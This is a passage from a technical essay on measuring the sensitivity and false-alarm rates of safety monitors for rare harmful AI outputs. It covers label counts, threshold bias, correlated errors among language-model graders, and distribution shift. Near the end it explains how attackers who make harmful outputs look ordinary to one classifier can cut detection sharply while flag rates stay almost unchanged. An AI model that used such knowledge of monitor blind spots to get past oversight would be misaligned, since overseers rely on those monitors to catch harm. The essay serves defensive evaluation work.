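| Youden threshold | Hundreds | Hundreds or more |
| Sensitivity, to within 8 points | 100 | None |

### What ordinary traffic provides

When harm is rare, almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic that a classifier flags is close to its false-positive rate. At the threshold of 3.09 in the running example, the operator flags 1,046 of the million outputs, 46 of them harmful and 1,000 harmless. The flag rate is 0.1046% and the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, so an operator with no labels can use the flag rate as an estimate and be off by less than a twentieth. The estimate errs on the cautious side, because any classifier better than guessing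 flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones. Anthropic used a month of real Claude traffic to get an upper bound on the false-positive rate in the same way.

With this much traffic, chance hardly affects the estimates. A count of 1,000 false alarms varies by about 62 either way, which puts the rate between 0.094% and 0.106% and determines the threshold to within about 0.02.

The flag rate becomes a worse approximation of the false-positive rate as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 3.72, the operator flags 24 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, so the flag rate is about a quarter higher than the false-positive rate. At 4.57, the operator flags 6 harmful and 2 harmless outputs, and the flag rate is four times the false-positive rate. The operator can read all eight of these flagged outputs, which also gives the precision directly.

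### Counting the positives behind a sensitivity estimate

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a classifier flags, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many harmful outputs the operator has found. If the true sensitivity is S and the operator has n₁ independent labelled harmful outputs, the estimate has a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/n₁), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.8.

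| Labelled positives | 95% interval | Random labels needed, 1 in 100 harmful | Random labels needed, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | ±14 points | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 400 | ±4 points | 40,000 | 4 million |

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general rule. To estimate sensitivity with a standard error of w at a base rate of π, the operator has to label about

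N = S(1 − S) / (w² × π)

randomly chosen outputs. Halving the base rate doubles the work. Accuracy has no such term, and about 160 labels always give it a standard error of 4 points. The same standard error for a sensitivity of 0.8 takes a million labels at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At one minute per label, that is about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person.

This is why results from settings where errors are common don't carry over. The hallucination detectors in the previous section did well with a few hundred labels, but if 1 in 10,000 outputs is unsafe, a random sample of a hundred labelled outputs would contain no unsafe ones 99% of the time.

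The formula also assumes independent positives. Operators often get theirs from a few testers or prompt templates, so many of them resemble one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies a standard correction to test prompts, and it works for labelled positives too. If they come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth only

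n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose four testers each produce 25 harmful outputs, with a correlation of 0.1. The 100 positives are worth about 29, and the interval is ±14 points instead of ±8.

The paper gives a real case in which the unit of counting is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the unit is the prompt, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated.

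### Looking for misses below the threshold

Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs never see what the classifier missed. At the 0.1% limit in the running example, 54 harmful outputs are among the 999,000 that were not flagged. A random check of 10,000 unflagged outputs would find 0.54 harmful ones on average, and it would find none 58% of the time. An operator could easily mistake finding none for evidence that the monitor misses nothing.

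The scores themselves suggest where to look. About 65,800 outputs score between the Youden threshold of 1.5 and the operator's threshold of 3.09, and 47 of them are harmful. Checking 10,000 of these finds about 7. But the operator can't simply add the 7 to the 46 harmful outputs already found among the flags, because the 10,000 are a sample from a larger band. Each find has to count for as many outputs as it represents:

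| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Expected finds | Each find counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 or more | 1,046 | 46 | 1,046 | 46 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 3.09 | 65,800 | 47 | 10,000 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Below 1.5 | 933,100 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 93 |

Typically, the operator finds 7 harmful outputs in the middle band and none in the lowest. The operator then estimates 46 + 7 × 6.6 = 92 harmful outputs in total and a sensitivity of 46/92, or 50%. This is close to the true value of 46%, but the estimate is very uncertain, because chance variation in the count of 7 alone would allow anything from 33% to 71%.

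The lowest band is a bigger problem. If the operator found one harmful output there, which has a 7% chance, it would count as 93 harmful outputs and halve the estimated sensitivity to 25%. If the operator found none, the 10,000 clean labels would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 280 harmful outputs in the band, and the sensitivity could be as low as 12%. The running example assumes that few harmful outputs score this low. A real operator would not know this, and a kind of harm that both classifiers miss would fall in this band.

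How the operator divides the labels among the bands matters a great deal. With 20,000 labels, the estimated number of missed outputs has the following standard deviation, compared with a true value of 54:

| How the operator spends the 20,000 labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| At random among all unflagged outputs | 51 |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 51 |
| 10,000 in each band | 30 |

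Dividing the traffic into bands helps here only if the operator also labels the middle band more heavily. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library for evaluating generative AI with few human labels. GLIDE offers Neyman allocation, which gives each band labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. In the running example, the lowest band contains only 7 of the 54 misses, but this rule would give it about 60% of the labels because finding one miss there changes the estimate so much.

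But the operator must know the standard deviations, and estimating them takes labels too. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) therefore keep the number of labels in each band proportional to the band's size, but use importance sampling to choose outputs unevenly within it. Each error found gets a weight of p/q, where p is the probability of picking that output in a uniform draw and q is the probability the operator uses. For example, an error counts a tenth as much if its output was ten times as likely to be picked as in a uniform draw.

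They measured misclassification rates on six datasets and divided the squared error of random sampling by that of their own estimates. A ratio of 2 means their estimates had half the squared error, or needed roughly half as many labels for the same accuracy.

| Dataset and labels | Bands only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 50 | – | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
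| Handwritten digits, 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |

On MNIST, a set of digit images with an error rate of 1%, the combined method reached a ratio of 8.97 with 100 labels, while bands alone gave no improvement. The method is clearly useful, although importance sampling alone sometimes did better. The rarest errors in these datasets were still 44 times as common as harm in the running example, and even a ninefold saving would only reduce a million labels to about 110,000.

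An operator can use a classifier's own scores to decide which outputs to label when testing that classifier. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* explains that a poor score wastes labels but does not bias the estimate, because the calculation uses the known probability of choosing each output. This works only if every output has some chance of selection. If the operator never labels outputs that score below 1.5, the estimated total omits the 7 harmful outputs there, and reweighting cannot correct for this.

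Marchant and Rubinstein label outputs in batches and use the labels from each batch to choose which outputs to label next. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests.

An operator who only wants harmful examples for training can label all of the roughly 10,700 outputs that score between 2.27 and 3.09. These contain about 30 harmful outputs, four times as many as a random 10,000 from the whole middle band. However, labelling them provides no information about misses that score below 2.27.

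### Test sets with extra positives

Most labelled sets contain far more harm than real traffic does, because developers add harmful outputs on purpose. The extra positives don't affect J or the likelihood ratio, which compare rates measured separately within the two groups, but they raise precision. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, the threshold of 3.09 would flag about 46 harmful outputs and 0.1 harmless ones, for a precision of over 99%. In the running example's traffic it is 4.4%. An operator who knows the base rate π can convert the test results with

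precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Adding positives is safe only if their scores are typical of harmful outputs. If every positive came from the monitor's own flags, its measured sensitivity would be 100%. If the operator also included all harmful outputs scoring between 2.27 and 3.09, measured sensitivity would be about 60%, still well above the true 46%. Sampling by score works only if the operator reweights the results.

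### Fitting the weights

Extra positives also make the fitted weights more accurate. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of positives, however many harmless outputs there are. A million labelled outputs with only 100 harmful ones therefore provide about as much information as you would expect from 100 positives.

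In the running example, with practically unlimited harmless outputs, Wang's formula gives each weight a standard error of 1/√n₁. That is 0.18 with 30 positives, compared with an ideal weight of 2.12. Errors of this size barely change the ranking of outputs, and on average they lower the sensitivity at the 0.1% limit by only about 0.2 percentage points. Measuring that sensitivity takes far more positives than building a good weighted sum, since an estimate from the same 30 would be uncertain by 18 percentage points either way.

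Wang also proves that an operator can discard most of the harmless outputs without losing accuracy, provided that those left still greatly outnumber the harmful ones. How many to keep depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. In the running example, few harmless outputs score near the harmful ones, and those few carry most of the information about the weights. Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs would use about a tenth of the information available with unlimited harmless outputs. With 100 harmless outputs per harmful one, the share rises to about half, and with 1,000 to about three quarters.

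The operator can use unlabelled traffic for this purpose, treating all of it as harmless. About 1 in 10,000 of those labels will be wrong. In principle these errors don't change the best ranking, because the share of outputs that are harmful at a given set of scores rises with the likelihood ratio.

Only the intercept then needs correcting, as with any set selected by label. Wang shows that this correction gives more accurate weights than reweighting the same outputs to make up for the missing ones. Copying each positive many times to balance the set adds no information and can make the weights less accurate.

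### Why flexible rules need more positives

Every extra weight has to come from the same positives. If the errors are independent and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the running example, then fitting k weights reduces the separation between the groups by about

(k − 1) / (2 × D × n₁),

where D is the best possible separation. With two classifiers, 30 positives and D = 3, the loss is 0.006 standard deviations. With ten classifiers it is 0.05, which costs about 2 points of sensitivity at the 0.1% limit. Adding all the squares and pairwise products of ten scores brings the number of weights to 65, more than twice the number of positives, and the formula no longer applies. The operator would then have to rely on a strong penalty to keep the weights sensible.

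Kernels and trees also make less efficient use of positives than a weighted sum does. In a weighted sum, every positive helps to estimate every weight, wherever its scores lie. A Gaussian kernel's prediction for an output depends mostly on labelled outputs with similar scores. If two scores are divided into five levels each, a hundred positives give an average of four for each of the 25 cells. With five scores there are 3,125 cells, and nearly all of them contain no positives. A stronger smoothness penalty makes the kernel use more information from neighbouring cells, but it also limits how curved the boundary can be.

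On straight-line data, Xu and colleagues' Gaussian kernel did worse than logistic regression when trained on 100 cases, about half of them positive. Finding 50 positives by random sampling from the running example's traffic would take half a million labels.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, studied the same problem with artificial data based on three groups of patients. They compared support vector machines, neural networks and random forests with logistic regression and single classification trees at different sample sizes, and concluded that the modern methods need a lot of data. Even the rarest outcome they studied affected 7.6% of patients.

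### The cost of choosing the threshold on the test data

The section on weighted sums showed that J comes out too high when it is measured on the labels used to choose the threshold, even for a classifier that is pure noise. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect in simulations of a test that works. True sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, so J was 0.68. With 40 people, the estimates were about 90% each, which would put J at about 0.80. With 200 people, they were about 86% each.

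The problem is worse when one group is small. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), Levis, Bhandari and colleagues pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 10% had major depression. In the full data, a cutoff of 8 gave the highest J, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sample sizes and chose the Youden cutoff separately in each sample.

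| People in the sample | People with depression, on average | Average error in sensitivity | Average error in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 points | +0.6 points |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 points | −0.3 points |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 points | −0.6 points |

Nearly all the optimism is in the sensitivity. With ten cases, lowering the cutoff just enough to catch one more raises sensitivity by 10 points and usually lowers specificity by much less. A monitor for rare harm would have the same problem, since its labelled sets usually contain too few positives.

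The cutoffs were also unstable. In samples of 100 they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples produced the correct cutoff of 8. In samples of 1,000, with about 100 cases each, they still ranged from 5 to 11. Two teams may therefore choose different Youden thresholds for the same classifier only because their samples differed.

When Levis and colleagues used a cutoff of 8 in every sample instead, the average error in sensitivity never exceeded 0.8 points. Testing on separate labelled outputs also removes the bias, but it makes the estimate much less precise when positives are scarce. Reserving half of 100 positives for testing widens the interval for a sensitivity of 0.8 from ±8 to ±11 points.

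Cross-validation, which Xu and colleagues used to choose their penalty, makes fuller use of the labels. If the operator chooses both the weights and the threshold again in each round, every positive counts once towards the measured sensitivity and is classified by a rule fitted without it. Leeflang and colleagues also tried smoothing the ROC curve and assuming a particular distribution for the scores. Both methods reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

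A false-alarm limit avoids much of this difficulty because the operator sets the threshold using only harmless outputs. If the weights also come from other data, every labelled unsafe output can be used to estimate sensitivity, and the estimate is unbiased. This is a practical advantage over the Youden threshold, regardless of how serious misses are relative to false alarms.

Whichever rule is used, the operator should report how uncertain J is. *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard* gives an interval that needs no simulation. The method first adds about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to each group, which lowers the estimate of J slightly and reduces small-sample bias when J is 0.8 or less. Suppose a monitor flags 24 of 30 harmful outputs and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones. The plain estimate of J is 0.70, the adjusted estimate is 0.66, and the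 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.77. Almost all of that width comes from the 30 harmful outputs, so labelling another 10,000 harmless ones would hardly narrow the interval.

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that averages the probabilities from three small neural networks to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in a text to hijack a model). On 50 test cases, its F1 score was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65, which was chosen by trying different thresholds on those same cases. On 200 cases from an unseen benchmark, its F1 score was 0.714.

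Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.65 threshold came from the 50 cases or from separate data. Tuning can't explain the whole drop, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, also fell from 0.947 to 0.747. This means the detector ranked the new cases less well. The F1 score of 0.714 is the best over all thresholds on the 200 cases, and flagging everything would have scored 0.667. At the threshold that gave 0.714, the detector caught 85% of the harmful cases and flagged 53% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.32.

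### Clean tests and close comparisons

A test may also produce no harmful outputs, even when the model sometimes produces them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how often this happens by chance. If the harm rate is p and the n prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT would produce none 73.1% of the time. Reducing this to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

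A test that finds no harmful outputs still sets an upper limit on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test. With none from 520 prompts, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, and with none from 2,100 it is below 0.14%. These limits are useful for common harms, but 0.14% is 14 times the base rate in the running example.

Comparing two systems takes more data than setting a limit for one. The same analysis finds that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would detect that fall only 22.6% of the time.

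An operator choosing between a weighted sum and a curved rule has the same difficulty, although testing both on the same positives helps. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm limit, the weighted sum catches 46 of 100 positives and the curved rule catches 50. They disagree on ten, of which the curved rule catches seven and the weighted sum three. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time. The operator would need about 490 positives to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

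Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared a stack of seven safeguards with its best single member. Each system faced 300 attempts, made up of three runs on the same 100 harmful requests. Seven attacks (2.3%) got through the full stack, and nine (3.0%) got through the best safeguard alone. A paired test gave a p-value of 1 in every run, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the comparison has "no resolution". Three hundred attempts are too few to show whether the other six safeguards help. If the attempts were independent and the two systems were tested separately, distinguishing 2.3% from 3.0% would take about 9,000 attempts on each.

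## Whether the labels match what the monitor will meet

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every label is correct and that the labelled outputs resemble those in real use. Often neither is true. A language model may do the labelling, reviewers may read only what the monitor flagged, and testers write many of the harmful examples.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Call whoever labels the outputs the grader, whether a person or a language model. Let ppv be the share of the grader's "harmful" verdicts that are right, and npv the share of its "harmless" verdicts that are right. Sun, Li and Zhou prove in *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard* that

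measured J = (ppv + npv − 1) × true J,

provided that the grader's errors are independent of the classifiers' scores once the truth is given. In other words, the harmless outputs that the grader wrongly calls harmful must score no higher than other harmless outputs, and the harmful ones it misses must score no lower than other harmful ones.

The proof takes two lines. Among outputs that the grader calls harmful, the monitor flags a share of ppv × sensitivity + (1 − ppv) × false-positive rate. Among those that the grader calls harmless, it flags (1 − npv) × sensitivity + npv × false-positive rate. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula. It holds for every combining function and threshold, so the rule with the highest measured J also has the highest true J. Wrong labels of this kind leave the best weights and the best threshold unchanged. (The paper's theorem on estimating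 J prints the factor on the wrong side. To recover the true J, the operator should divide by it.)

Sun, Li and Zhou checked this on simulated patients, using 1,000 datasets per setting. The graders' sensitivity and specificity were equal, at 100%, 95%, 90% or 85%. The table shows the average J on new cases when the best possible J was 0.70.

| Training cases | Share ill | Perfect grader | 95% | 90% | 85% |
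|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| 400 | 25% | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.668 | 0.656 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.641 | 0.620 | 0.591 | 0.553 |

J in the top right cell would have been only about 0.47 if measured against the faulty labels, so these figures must be measured against the patients' true condition. Even a poor grader lowers J only slightly with 400 training cases, but it lowers J by 0.09 with 100. However, the rarest condition in the simulations affected a quarter of the patients, and the factor falls sharply when harm is much rarer than that.

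A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would be very good. The table shows how it would affect a monitor with a true J of 0.87, as in the running example. The last two rows are for a real grader based on GPT-5 and are calculated from figures in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026). That paper compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on 1,250 prompts and their responses, with a separate verdict for each of four kinds of harm.

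| Grader and outputs | ppv | npv | Factor | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented grader, half harmful | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Invented grader, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5 on prompts, 17% harmful | 0.820 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 on responses, 2.9% harmful | 0.231 | 0.984 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the grader calls about 10,100 of the million outputs harmful, but only 95 of them are. The best threshold is still 1.5, but the operator could hardly find it. Lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 raises the true J by 0.11 and the measured J by only 0.001. Even with the grader's verdicts on all million outputs, chance would move the measured increase by about 0.002 either way.

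The operator can largely solve this problem by having people check the outputs that the grader called harmful. At one minute each, that takes about 170 hours, compared with 16,700 for reading everything. Checking removes the false positives and leaves 95 outputs that are actually harmful, which brings the factor back to almost 1.

### Other measures under wrong labels

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version of the result, for balanced error, which equals (1 − J)/2, and for the area under the ROC curve. This version also covers treating all unlabelled traffic as harmless, where the factor is one minus the base rate and so practically 1 when harm is rare. The paper shows that balanced error is essentially the only measure that is robust to label errors in this way. For other measures, the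 best cut on the estimated probability of harm depends on the grader's error rates or on the true base rate.

This is an advantage of J over the cost rule. If an operator estimates likelihood ratios from the balanced set in the first row of the table, the estimates can never rise above 21, even for a clearly harmful output, because about 5% of the outputs labelled harmless are harmful. An operator whose costs require a ratio of 100 would flag nothing, and one whose costs require 10 would flag only outputs with a true ratio of at least 19. A false-alarm limit avoids this problem, because the labelling errors don't change the ranking of outputs and the operator can set the limit using ordinary traffic, without a grader.

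Maximizing J on a grader's labels can give the wrong threshold when the grader makes more mistakes on some outputs than on others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies graders whose error rate depends on the output but not on whether it is truly harmful. If such a grader errs most on borderline cases, its labels still preserve the ranking of outputs and the rule of flagging whatever is more likely harmful than not, but generally not the Youden threshold. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, so that an output with exactly a 10% chance of harm is on the Youden threshold. If the grader is wrong about 20% of such outputs, it will call 26% of them harmful. If it errs much less elsewhere, the overall share it calls harmful stays near 10%. It then calls these outputs harmful much more often than average, so the threshold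 moves down.

### Graders that share the classifiers' errors

Sun, Li and Zhou can argue for independence in their medical data because one group of doctors recorded the symptoms and more senior doctors made the diagnosis separately. There is no such separation when a language model grades a guard model's outputs, since both learned from similar text and may react to the same words. Hu and colleagues had two language models sort the GPT-5 grader's 329 mistakes on responses by cause. The models assigned 43% to alarming vocabulary and 47% to educational or explanatory framing, both of which could easily cause guard models to make mistakes too.

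Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one study, 15 open-weight models judged true and false factual claims. The average correlation between models was 0.25 for their written answers and 0.28 for probes on their activations. Two probes accepted the same false claim less often than two models did in writing, but only because the probes were more accurate. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for one kind of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, yet the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

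Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same thing for judges that choose the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built on open-weight models and 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (0.60 on a set of safety comparisons). It was only 0.07 between leading commercial models and open-weight ones. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports substantially higher correlations within a company, as well as among more accurate models.

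Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each strong judge was independently wrong 4% of the time, each would appear to be 92% accurate, as these three were, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Under the same assumptions, the correlation with the weaker judges would be about 0.10, close to the measured 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that extra label errors had little effect, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter.

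Even a low correlation has a large effect on measured J when harm is rare. The table uses the same invented grader and million outputs as before, with the monitor set at its Youden threshold.

| Correlation of errors on harmless outputs | Harmless outputs that both get wrong | Measured sensitivity | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 670 | 7% | 0.008 |
| 0.07 | 2,410 | 25% | 0.18 |
| 0.21 | 5,880 | 59% | 0.53 |

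In every row, the true sensitivity is 93% and the true J is 0.87. At a correlation of 0.21, almost all of the measured J comes from the monitor flagging the same outputs that the grader mislabels. Choosing weights or a threshold to maximise measured J would make the monitor better at reproducing the grader's labels. In the extreme case, where the grader wrongly labels as harmful exactly the 1% of harmless outputs that score highest, a threshold of 2.33 has a measured J of 0.998 and a true J of 0.74.

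When half the outputs in a test set are harmful, a correlation of 0.21 raises the measured J only from 0.82 to 0.85. Operators who must use a language model as the grader should therefore test on sets with many harmful outputs and have people check the positives.

Adding a second grader is a poor substitute for that check, because both graders may make the same mistakes. If two graders each wrongly label 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs as harmful, and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only about 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they will both be wrong on about 5,640. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Using a grader with a different design doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs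 as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model.

Two graders can agree on most responses and still often disagree about which ones are harmful. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares Llama Guard with a judge based on DeepSeek on 400 responses. They agreed on 90% of them, mostly because both passed 325. Of the 75 responses that at least one of them called unsafe, they agreed on only 36. Youden's J is 0.54 for the DeepSeek judge when Llama Guard's labels are treated as the truth, and 0.66 for Llama Guard when the DeepSeek judge's labels are.

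Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that needs no labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. An operator could adapt this check by asking separately whether an output is harmful and whether it is harmless. The check misses every case in which both models are consistently wrong. A detector trained on labelled examples to find the remaining shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data and about 0.65 on new datasets.

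Correcting the measured J for shared errors is harder still. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that existing corrections give wrong results, with no sign that anything is wrong, if the reference labels share the judges' biases. Its own estimator assumes a model of the errors that did not fit any of the real judge panels tested.

### Checking only what the monitor flagged

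Even if people correctly label every output they read, the labels can mislead when the monitor determines which outputs they read. Suppose an operator runs one of the two classifiers from the running example at a 0.1% false-alarm limit, has people read its flags, and treats everything else as harmless. The operator then tests the other classifier on the same records. Each classifier actually catches 17% of harmful outputs, but on these labels the first appears to catch 100% and the second 17%. The operator would reject the second classifier, even though it is equally good and worth adding because it catches mostly different cases.

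In Hu and colleagues' data, 32 of the 141 harmful responses followed prompts that the human annotators had rated safe. If reviewers read responses only when the prompt looked harmful, they would never see those 32, and the prompt filter would seem to miss nothing.

Reading a few unflagged outputs as well still gives biased estimates if the operator pools all the labels without weighting them. Suppose reviewers read every output flagged at the Youden threshold in the running example, and a tenth of the rest. The unweighted labels give a sensitivity of 99%, a false-positive rate of 42% and a J of 0.57, while the true figures are 93%, 7% and 0.87. Weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents, as in stratified sampling, removes the bias.

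Selective review distorts fitted probabilities less than it distorts J. If reviewers choose outputs based only on their classifier scores, the share of harmful outputs at any given scores is the same among reviewed outputs as in all traffic. Logistic regression on the reviewed outputs therefore still estimates the right weights, provided the log-odds of harm are linear in the scores across the whole range and the operator leaves out unreviewed outputs instead of counting them as harmless. The operator can't check the linearity assumption at scores where no outputs were reviewed.

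A related shortcut is to re-check only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-checked 1,420 of its classifier's apparent failures on public benchmarks and found that some labels were wrong, although most of the false alarms were real mistakes. This method misses cases where the classifier and the label are both wrong, so those cases still count as correct. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and the labels are 95% accurate. After a perfect check of every disagreement, the classifier will appear 90.5% accurate if its errors are independent of the label errors, and 91.9% accurate if the two have a correlation of 0.21.

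In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) use one-sided labels to rank a monitor's alarms by how likely they are to be false, so that reviewers can dismiss the likely false ones first. The method learns from 40 agent records that raised no alarm and that people had verified as safe, together with a pool of unlabelled alarms. The monitor accepted all the known safe records, but false alarms are safe records that it flagged. The researchers therefore shift the known safe examples towards the monitor's decision boundary before comparing them with the alarms.

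They tested the ranking on 4,054 new alarms from two monitors, of which 638 were false.

| Alarms reviewed | False alarms found by the method | By the monitor's own score | Expected from a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 203) | 94 | 34 | 32 |
| 20% (about 811) | 241 | 121 | 128 |

The monitors' own scores were useless for finding false alarms, and the new method found two to three times as many in the same reading time. Even so, 397 of the 638 false alarms were in the 80% of alarms that reviewers would not reach. Reviewers also can't estimate the overall share of false alarms from the ones they read, since 46% of the first 203 alarms were false, compared with 16% of the whole set. Because the method ranks only alarms, it can't find harmful outputs that the monitors missed, so sensitivity and J remain unknown.

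### When harm becomes more or less common

Conditions also change after the operator has collected the labels. In the simplest case, only the base rate of harmful outputs changes, and harmful and harmless outputs each keep the same distribution of scores. Sensitivity, the false-positive rate, J, the likelihood ratio at every score and the best weights then stay the same, but precision and the best threshold under the cost rule change.

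Suppose harm in the running example becomes ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000. At the threshold of 3.09, precision rises from 4.4% to 32%. For an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold falls from 2.27 to 1.5, which is the Youden threshold. If someone notices the change in the base rate, the operator only has to move the threshold, without collecting new labels.

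An imperfect grader makes J look less stable than it is, because ppv depends on the base rate. With the invented grader and independent errors, the measured J would rise from 0.008 to 0.075 without any change in the monitor, and an operator tracking it would record a ninefold improvement.

### When the harmful outputs themselves change

The harmful outputs that testers elicit differ from those that real users elicit, and users who want harmful outputs change their methods when a monitor blocks them. Sensitivity, J, the likelihood ratio and the best weights can all change as a result, because they depend on what harmful outputs look like. Only the false-positive rate is unaffected, because it depends on harmless outputs alone.

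Suppose attackers learn to make harmful outputs look entirely ordinary to the first classifier in the running example, while the second works as before. J on the old test set is still 0.87, but at the 0.1% limit the sum of the two scores now catches 6% of harmful outputs instead of 46%. The second classifier alone would catch 17%.

The operator would have trouble noticing, because flags per million outputs would fall only from 1,046 to about 1,006, little more than ordinary random variation. Reviewers would confirm about 6 harmful outputs instead of 46, but they would see the same drop if harm had become eight times rarer. The operator can find out whether harm is rarer or better hidden only by labeling outputs that score below the threshold or by having testers try new attacks.

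A low false-alarm rate on live traffic is no evidence that a monitor still catches harm, because sensitivity can fall sharply while the false-alarm rate barely changes. When Hu and colleagues' grader was moved from prompts to responses, its sensitivity fell from 92% to 48%, but its false-positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 4.8%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a range of public benchmarks. All four guard models it tested raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. It links high miss rates to kinds of harm outside the guards' documented coverage.

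### Simple rules and regular refitting

A flexible rule can fit the testers' habits. Suppose the testers worked from a few templates, so the scores of their harmful outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 on each classifier, compared with 1 for real users' harmful outputs. The best rule for the testers' outputs at a 0.1% limit flags a small disc of scores centred on (2.8, 2.8). The table compares this rule with the plain sum.

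| Rule | Testers' harmful outputs caught | Real users' harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Disc fitted to the testers' outputs | 51% | 33% |
| Plain sum | 43% | 46% |

The disc looks clearly better than the sum on the testers' outputs. In use, it misses outputs such as (4, 4), which both classifiers score very high, because the testers produced almost nothing like them. The sum relies only on higher scores meaning more harm, which is more likely to stay true when people change their methods.

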